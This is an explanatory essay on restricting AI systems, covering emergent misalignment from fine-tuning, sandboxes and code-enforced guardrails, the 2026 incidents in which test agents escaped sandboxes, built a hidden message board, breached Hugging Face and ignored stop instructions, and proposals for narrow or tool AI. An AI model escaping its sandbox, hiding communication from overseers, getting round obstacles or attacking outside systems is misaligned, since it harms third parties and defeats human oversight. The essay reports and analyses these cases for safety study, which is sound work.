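*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with security flaws and no warning about them. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, and about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, compared with none from the original model. These answers included dangerous advice and proposals that AI should enslave humans.

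Fine-tuning on the same flawed code did not have this broad effect when the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it. One explanation is that the model learned something general from the original examples, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users, because this accounted for all of them.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models with as few as 500 million weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. A group at OpenAI found patterns of activation in affected models that corresponded to something like a villainous character. The group could largely restore normal behaviour by fine-tuning the models on a few hundred harmless examples.

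All these training examples contained something harmful, so the results do not suggest that fine-tuning a model on correct beam calculations would make it malicious. The more realistic danger is a dataset with faults its owner has overlooked. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on old customer-service records without noticing that many of the replies misled customers.

Testing the product only on its intended task may not reveal the damage. In another of Betley's experiments, the model gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and seemed normal otherwise. If AlphaGo's developers had trained it on thousands of bad moves, it would only have become bad at Go. But a fine-tuned language model can still write about anything, so its developers also have to test it on subjects the product isn't meant to handle.

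## Limiting what general AI agents can reach, 2025 to 2026

AlphaGo could only play a move, pass or resign. A language-model agent that controls a computer can type any command, write and run a program, or fill in a form on a website, so its developers can't rely on a short list of allowed actions. Instead, they restrict what the agent's commands can reach, train it to refuse some requests, or do both.

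In 2025, researchers found that some language models tampered with a chess game when told to win and given access to the computer running it. Broersen had objected that Omohundro's argument simply assumed a chess player with wider powers. That objection is weaker now that developers sell systems with those powers. The models tampered only to win the game, so the finding doesn't show that a model will protect itself from being switched off.

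### Isolation and least privilege

A sandbox is usually a simulated computer where an agent can run programs without affecting the machine underneath. Developers control its network connections separately. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 breach, the company's research sandboxes before that month gave agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software, while other controls determined which outside machines the agents could contact.

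Complete isolation is inconvenient because programmers constantly download other people's software packages. OpenAI therefore ran an internal service that let agents install packages without connecting to the internet. But such a service normally has to connect to the internet itself to fetch new packages, so an agent that finds a flaw in it might be able to use it to reach the internet.

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that adds up a company's invoices needs permission to read them, but not to delete them or send email. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeys it, the missing permissions limit the damage. Least privilege is the first of the ten principles for managing agents that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published alongside the Singapore consensus in July.

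Although the principle is easy to apply to an invoice agent, it is hard to apply to a general one because the seller cannot know in advance which permissions it will need. Each refused permission also makes the agent less useful.

### Rules enforced outside the model

An airline's customer-service agent has a fixed job and a few tools for tasks such as looking up, changing and refunding bookings. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the rules for such agents can be enforced by checks in ordinary program code, which they call symbolic guardrails. The usual alternatives are to train the model to behave or to have a second AI model judge its actions. Both reduce mistakes but do not rule any out.

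Suppose the model sends a request to cancel a ticket. The code first checks that the customer owns the ticket and that the flight has not left. If either check fails, the code returns an error message and rejects the request, even if the customer persuaded the model to make it. AlphaGo's software similarly let the networks choose only among legal moves.

Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard tests) of agent safety and security. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules, and in another 19 it received only loose goals, such as declining anything "unsafe", without a definition of the word. Only seven contained rules precise enough to check. In five of those seven, the rules covered everything the agent did, and all five were for agents with a fixed job.

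The researchers then examined the rules for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety rules, so they had language models write some. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 percent, and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks. The share was much lower for medicine (34 of 57) than for the airline (42 of 51) or the car (17 of 18). For example, code could not stop an agent from inventing facts or decide whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

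Finally, they ran the agents with and without the guardrails. In both cases the model's instructions contained all the rules.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
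| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, with users trying to break the rules | 62% | – | – |

The code rejected every action that would have broken an enforceable rule, so no run with guardrails broke one. The agents did not complete fewer tasks with guardrails. They completed clearly more in the car and medical tests, but the airline test, with only 50 tasks, was too small to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, since a model that learns why the code blocked an action can try a permitted one.

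The choice of tools also affected how often the medical agent broke rules. It broke a rule in 39 percent of its runs when it had two generic tools that could send any request to the records system, and in 23 percent when it had eight specific ones. It also completed slightly more tasks with the generic tools (64 percent against 59), but this advantage disappeared once the researchers added the guardrails.

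Language models played the customers in these tests, and real people may behave differently. The larger limitation is that somebody has to write the rules beforehand. That is feasible for airline bookings, but nobody can list all the harmful commands for an agent that can run any program, and the same command may be harmless on one machine and destructive on another.

### Refusals and tiered releases

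Developers of general-purpose products rely heavily on refusal limits, and some now set different limits for different customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about attacking computer systems, and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. A month earlier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in the company's risk framework.

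Tiered release is attractive in computer security because a defender looking for flaws in a bank's software needs much the same skills as a thief, and removing the knowledge from the model would take it from both. But tiered release works only as well as its filter and its identity checks on customers, since a thief who steals a tester's password gets the full version.

Some limits are invisible to the user. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, the document that Anthropic published with Fable 5 in June describes measures that make the model worse at certain work on developing large language models. They include changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activations and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that they would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Hiding the limit makes it harder to get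 around, because someone testing different wordings can't easily tell which one worked. But a researcher with a legitimate purpose may rely on a poor answer, when an open refusal would have sent them elsewhere.

### Unable or prevented

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument may be that the system is unable to cause a certain harm even if every safeguard fails, or that it is able to cause the harm but the safeguards will prevent it.

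A claim of inability and a claim of prevention need different evidence. For AlphaGo, anyone could establish inability by reading the list of outputs. For a language model, developers have to try hard to make it do the harmful thing and see it fail, and they may not have tried hard enough. The result also applies only to the model they tested, and its successor may succeed. To support a claim of prevention, developers attack the safeguards instead. They have to show that the safeguards hold against the model as well as human intruders, since a capable model may find flaws that people have missed.

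Testing whether a model is unable to do dangerous things is itself risky. A refusal would hide what the model can do, so the testers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The sandbox and the model's remaining training are then the only safeguards against a capable system reaching other people's computers. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of this kind.

### The Hugging Face breach

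In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Starting on 8 July, some of them exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service and reached the internet. They found login credentials that people had accidentally made public and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the "workers" that serve its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code.

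OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. The behavior resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, which had a harmless goal and took whatever access would help it reach that goal.

OpenAI's account adds a cause that is missing from the chess robot argument. During earlier training, some tasks were impossible to complete as intended, often because a tool was broken or a file was out of reach. Agents that probed the system to get round the obstacle were sometimes rewarded, which made such behaviour more common. The agents may therefore have been repeating a habit as much as reasoning from a goal. If so, developers can reduce the problem by repairing their training tasks, though this would not help against a tendency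 that comes from having any goal at all.

Impossible tasks were also a factor in the July test. The test had 898 exercises, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the service, and those credentials let them store files as well as install packages. Separate credentials with narrower permissions would probably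 have made the message board much harder to build.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around this time, an internal team observes the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but those on call advise that they need not stop it |
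| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service, and switch it off |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents get out through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

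Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. The managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board, although other employees had seen it. The repairs in early July fixed particular flaws, but agents skilled at finding flaws still shared a service with a route to the outside, which was what had made those flaws dangerous.

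The missing refusal limits also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with models that had the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. Their tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. That is a large effect for written instructions, though OpenAI already understood the situation it was testing.

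### Anthropic's incidents

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cyber tests and stopped all such testing the same day. A week later, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained access to real organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. The models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the released products.

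Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, which made a real company's website look like part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 attacked one such website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Training a model not to attack real companies offers little protection when it has been told that the companies are imaginary.

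Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed in August, reported no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find configuration errors that models had used. Anthropic also introduced a filter that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases from evaluations and internal use, some involving American government websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates them as much less severe. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives examples. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's scientific tool and exploited a flaw to run its own commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online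 form after being told to stop before that step. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and their system marked the tip as spam.

These cases caused little harm. But they may raise more concern about limits than the cyber tests do, because nobody had asked these models to attack anything, and they bypassed small obstacles they met in ordinary work.

### The pauses and the offline web

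OpenAI shut down the research model behind the breach in late July and stopped training models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the company reduced standing permissions, isolated untrusted code more strictly and extended its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

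A smaller escape tested these arrangements on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent found that a configuration error had left a narrow connection to the internet, and used it to ask a public chatbot questions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Such a delay would have been tolerable in July, when the agents needed three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's production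 systems, but a faster attack would leave less time to intervene.

OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, then resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangement. The models now train in an "offline world", which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as a stored collection of web pages. Agents can still practise searching and browsing there but can't reach live websites.

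The offline world is not fully sealed, because OpenAI's staff need some connections to run and monitor the experiments. The company had its strongest models attack copies of the system. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models found flaws in almost every service kept for measurement, logging and login, and these flaws gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and passed messages between supposedly isolated tasks. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The company has made such attacks part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed. Its claims depend on the restrictions working, since the same tests showed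 how capable the models were.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

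On 9 October, Anthropic cut back live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It moved some public tests offline, abandoned others, and began removing training tasks that reward a model for getting round restrictions. Its new blocking tools stopped all the cases it had just disclosed. OpenAI replayed the July breach with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Both results are encouraging, but the designers already knew which incidents they had to catch. KataGo's developer trained the program against a known attack, but a variation of that attack still worked.

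OpenAI still held in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that its most advanced models should train without live internet access. It was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has said the internet restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified those safeguards. The ban covers training, where nobody depends on the agent to book a flight or repair a website. Released products need wider access to be useful, so for them OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

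## Proposals to build only narrow AI, 2012 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 restricting agents that could already do almost anything on a computer. Several writers have argued that developers shouldn't build such agents at all. Their proposals limit different things, though people often describe them all as keeping AI narrow. Some proposals would stop an AI system from acting on its own, however many subjects it covers, while others would confine each system to one kind of task.

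### Karnofsky's tool AI

The Singularity Institute was a charity that wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals compatible with what people want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute. Even if it built its agent and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the safety argument, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90 percent, because nobody could have tested the theory before relying on it completely.

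Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which differs only in its second step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action scores highest on some measure, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user this action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

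A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose either version. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive its user, because neither step is an instruction to maximise anything. He distinguished it from an "oracle", which in the institute's discussions usually meant an agent that people locked in a box and questioned.

Tool AI in this sense limits a system's autonomy but not its generality. Karnofsky hoped for a tool version of artificial general intelligence that could advise people on any subject. AlphaGo was narrow, but it chose its moves during a match without human approval, so by Karnofsky's definition it was acting as an agent. The same program would be a tool if it showed a student the moves it rated highest.

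He also answered three objections. The first was that powerful AI would have to improve itself and so become an agent. He replied that programmers could run the improvement for a fixed number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. The second was that a tool might need more data, and he replied that it could recommend collecting it. The third was that somebody might launch an agent to gain power over rivals. He replied that such people would probably ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures against them.

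### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that tool AI sounds simple when described in English but would be hard to build, though he did not call it a bad idea. A general version of Google Maps would need to understand what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find good plans among too many to check, and explain the chosen plan. Nobody had said how any of these parts would work, and he thought that building them safely would take the same skills as building a safe agent.

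Explaining a system's recommendations is a particular problem. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A biologist who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer drug may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could require plans that people understand, but they would then have to score the explanations, and that score could be flawed, as any objective can.

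For example, suppose the designers of a route planner score it on how accurately it predicts arrival times. One route takes between 20 and 40 minutes depending on traffic, and another always takes 45. The planner would recommend the slower route because it can predict its time perfectly. If the designers scored it on drivers' satisfaction instead, it could learn to overstate every journey time so that drivers were pleased to arrive early. In both cases the planner only displays information, as Karnofsky wanted.

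Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers move data in memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People forget programs like these and notice the ones that need their input.

Language models have since provided some evidence for both men's views. A language model on its own is close to Karnofsky's tool, since it returns text and stops, and it covers a very wide range of subjects. But developers turned these models into agents by adding software that runs the text as commands and sends back the results. Karnofsky saw the separation between producing text and acting on it as the safeguard, yet this separation makes the second step as easy to add as to leave out. A general tool therefore protects people only while everyone who controls it keeps it a tool, whereas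 the safety of a program that has learned only Go does not depend on such restraint.

### Drexler's specialised services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to limit each system to a task. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumed a difficult starting point. AI can already improve AI, nobody can read what the resulting systems contain, and companies will use them whether or not anyone has solved the problem of control. He proposed four steps:

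1. Use the available AI to rewrite a capable system in the smallest form that still passes tests of its ability to learn. (MDL stands for minimum description length.)
2. Teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, and record what goes in.
3. Return each specialist to a saved state after a task, so that it doesn't accumulate information.
4. Link the specialists through fixed formats, such as engineering specifications.

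Suppose two systems learn equally well from lessons. One takes up ten gigabytes and already contains an English dictionary, while the other takes up one gigabyte and has to learn English from the start. The first step selects the smaller system, which could not work out the vocabulary by reasoning because nothing about a dog implies the word "dog". Drexler expected the same step to remove plans about the outside world, because detailed plans take up space and the tests of learning don't require them.

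This is a knowledge limit, and Drexler admitted that people would sometimes find it extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from everyday facts. Deleting most of a current model's knowledge may also delete much of its ability to learn, if the two develop together. GPT-3 became able to pick up tasks from examples by training on an enormous amount of text.

In his later work, Drexler relied less on keeping AI systems ignorant. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of a translation program, which might translate better if it knew psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler thought such a program could have superhuman knowledge of the world and still be safe. Its task is to turn one text into another and ends there, so, as with AlphaFold 2, influencing what happens afterwards would not help it do the task.

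Drexler argued that people could get general AI abilities without building a general agent. In his model, comprehensive AI services, some services do tasks such as translation or aircraft design, and others develop new services when somebody needs them. AI can speed up AI research one task at a time. The improvement happens in the development process, so a translation program stays the same until its developers replace it. Agents would exist as products for particular jobs, and he saw no special value in one that rewrote itself.

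Companies now sell AI as a service, but without the division of labour Drexler favoured. A single general model often translates, programs and does many other tasks, and it can also run as an agent. Drexler foresaw part of the danger, and his list of risks includes services that help people build dangerous agents or give more power to people who mean harm.

### Aguirre's three properties and two computing limits

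Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, in its full version of March 2025, contains the most detailed of these plans. He would prohibit superintelligence. Below that level, he would discourage developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A system could have one or two of these properties, under rules that become stricter as they add up:

| Tier | Which systems | Required before training | Required before release |
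|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

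AlphaFold is in tier 1 because it is strong only in intelligence. Aguirre would probably put a narrow system with expert knowledge of virology in a higher tier, since it could help someone make a weapon. His other examples show how hard it could be to sort systems into tiers. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so it falls in tier 1. He rates the game program MuZero as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in tier 2, but each trained copy of MuZero plays only one game. Aguirre seems to have rated the method, and a regulator who rated a trained copy would put it one tier lower.

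The two limits in tier 4 are 10²⁷ floating-point operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. A cluster working at the speed limit would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. As of March 2025, no one had used that much computation to train a model. Aguirre counts the computation used to prepare data, to fine-tune the model, and to train any larger model whose answers it learned from. A company therefore could not stay below the limit by training a huge model and releasing only a small copy of it.

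Aguirre would enforce the limits mainly through hardware, because a few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them. Chips can contain a secret key that lets them sign messages, and Aguirre describes several uses for this. A chip could need a fresh licence after each block of computation, so that withholding the licence would switch the model off. It could refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also prove roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply to a server within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from it.

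For systems below the limits, he would hold the developers of any system with all three properties liable for harm even if nobody could prove that they had been careless. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was small, weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Building a narrow system would then save a company money, which it mostly does not do now.

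Aguirre acknowledges that the computing limits would become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large models improved at the same rate, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would match one trained three years earlier with nearly 16 times as many. Regulators would have to lower the limit to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations after three years to block the same abilities. The plan also requires at least the United States and China to decide separately that they don't want superintelligence, and then to check on each other. Aguirre warns that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others. A very capable general adviser may be easy to turn into an agent, as happened with language models.

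### Suleyman and Yampolskiy

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a new research team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). The team would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. Suleyman said that nobody he had met could explain how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He expected superhuman systems, each built for one field, to pose less severe problems.

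Medicine is Suleyman's main example. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved at most about 20 percent. The system, which he describes as an "orchestrator", coordinates general-purpose language models. Because those models are not specialised, the product's narrowness depends on the software around them.

Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that will help them learn, act and be productive. Such a companion would need to cover most subjects and do things on its user's behalf, so it is hard to call domain-specific. Suleyman does not say how narrow a system has to be or how much autonomy is too much. Without such a standard, Microsoft could describe almost any model as humanist, and outsiders could not show that the label was wrong.

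Roman Yampolskiy, who has long studied AI confinement, took a firmer position at a conference in Seoul in September 2026. According to Viet Nam News (2026), he said that "useful narrow tools for specific problems", such as protein folding, could still bring much of AI's financial and scientific benefit. He argued that a narrow system fails within its task, whereas a general agent can fail in ways its developers can't predict. He dismissed many of the large laboratories' safeguards as "after-the-fact filtering". He said developers should not build superintelligence until they know how to control it, and accepted that this amounts to a ban because he believes they will never learn how.

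Yampolskiy wanted as little regulation as possible for narrow tools that people choose to use, on the grounds that such tools don't harm anyone else. This is the weakest part of his position, because narrow tools can harm people who didn't choose to use them. A face-matching program can identify the wrong person, and a drug-design program can propose poisons. Aguirre handles this problem better in his discussion of virology systems.

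### What the public warnings ask for

Three well-known statements have followed the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates, and none of them asks developers to build only narrow AI.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no remedy, so people who disagreed about narrow AI, bans and regulation could all sign it.

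In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. A note above the statement praises AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring. But the ban would not cover a general agent with roughly human abilities, so a developer could comply without building narrow AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among more than 50,000 signatories, and the total had passed 71,000 by July 2026.

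Employees of the leading laboratories published the third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. Willison (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among 1,324 names. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that the employees asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet.

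The request is therefore milder than a ban, but it would require some of the same monitoring. To pace AI development, a government would have to know who was training what, and Aguirre's signed chips and computing records are one way to find out.

### Competition between tools and agents

Even if tools are safer, companies may not stick to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because customers will prefer agents and because agents will be more intelligent.

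The commercial argument is that people who approve each action slow everything down. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of time taken by people | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
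| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

As the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing people from the process. Gwern's example is high-speed trading, where if a person causes half the delay, a faster program can at most double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern says that in a form of chess where humans and programs played as teams, human mistakes increasingly decided the games by about 2007.

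The formula also shows that the argument is weak where human review takes up little of the total time. If chemists spent one month of a ten-year drug project reviewing the candidates an AI proposed, removing that review would save less than one percent of the time. Competition will therefore push hardest for autonomy in fast work such as trading and computer security, and much less in fields where laboratory tests or clinical trials take most of the time.

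Gwern's second argument is that choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose a program has to find which of 1,024 increasing doses of a chemical is the first toxic one, knowing that the lowest is safe and the highest is toxic. If it can choose which dose to test next, it can halve the range each time and finish in 10 tests. If it has to take the results in random order, it needs about 680 on average. Choosing which parts of a text to concentrate on, or how long to work on a problem, helps in the same way. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to just display information.

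But many of these choices give a system no power over the outside world. AlphaGo's search made thousands of choices per move about which positions to examine, and those choices could affect only the next move. A program that picks the next dose has agency in Gwern's sense and still has an action limit. The proof also covers only how well the best systems perform, not the damage done by an agent that has learned to act when it should have done nothing.

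DeepMind's cooling controller is good evidence for Gwern's commercial argument, since it went from tool to agent at the operators' request. But it stayed narrow, so the pressure he describes removed a limit on its autonomy but not on its scope.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the usefulness of general AI is mixed. DeepMind's specialised systems have led in protein structure and genetics, where there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. For work that customers describe in words, companies have mostly adapted general models, which saves them from collecting data for each task. The Center for AI Safety reported in October 2025 that the best general agent could complete only 2.5 percent of a set of real work projects, although agents have become much more capable since. Hong and colleagues found with their guardrails that restricting an agent need not make it less useful.

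A company may still fear that its rivals will be less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard example from game theory to this. Suppose two companies can each build restricted tools or unrestricted agents, and a company's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival builds tools | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds tools | 3 | 0 |
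| Company builds agents | 5 | 1 |

Each company earns more by building agents, whatever its rival does, so both build them and earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned by building tools. If a law made agents cost their developer an extra 2.5 in expected damages, building them would earn 2.5 against a rival with tools and −1.5 against a rival with agents, so tools would be the better choice in both cases. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to work this way. They need to apply to every serious competitor, including those abroad, or a careful company will again have a financial incentive to build agents.

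The companies' leaders describe their position in similar terms. Suleyman wrote that less safe models might develop faster and that overcoming this would take coordination between companies and governments. According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman said after the July breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Competition is therefore a serious objection to asking one company to restrain itself, but a much weaker one to rules that bind every company.

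### Combining narrow systems

Drexler warned in 2015 that people could assemble safe components into a risky system, and by 2019 he argued that a large enough set of linked services would amount to general intelligence. He saw this as an advantage, since people would get general abilities from parts they could inspect.

Inspecting each service separately is not enough, though, because services that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. One that finds people's addresses and one that writes persuasive letters can together run a fraud. There are also many more combinations to test than services, since 20 services can form 3.2 million sequences of five, counting sequences that repeat a service.

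In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes keeping people in charge of the combined system. No component should come close to general intelligence, and the components should exchange information in a form that humans can follow. His computing limits would do little to restrict such a system, because a collection of small specialists might use far less than 10²⁷ operations in total. The tiers would do more if regulators applied them to the combined system, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk uses.

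Whether a combination of narrow components stays narrow depends largely on what links them. The linked systems at Isomorphic Labs can still only propose molecules, because no part deals with anything else. But a language model that coordinates an email program, a payment service and a tool for running code can use them for almost any purpose, even though each may be narrow. The language model is then the general system, and an effective restriction would have to apply to its choices.

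### Whether the largest benefits need general AI

Many people want general AI because they expect it to cure diseases and solve problems that narrow tools cannot. Aguirre replies that some of the most capable systems are already narrow, and that there are plenty of human scientists to use them. Physicists, he says, need better instruments more than they need an artificial physicist. He concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but a society that waits can still build general AI later, and it may not get another chance if it builds it too early.

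The disagreement depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. Suppose general AI would bring one unit of benefit a year, that building it now carries a probability *p* of a disaster that ends all benefit, and that waiting *d* years would remove the risk. Over the next *T* years, building now is worth (1 − p)T on average and waiting is worth T − d. Building now is better only if

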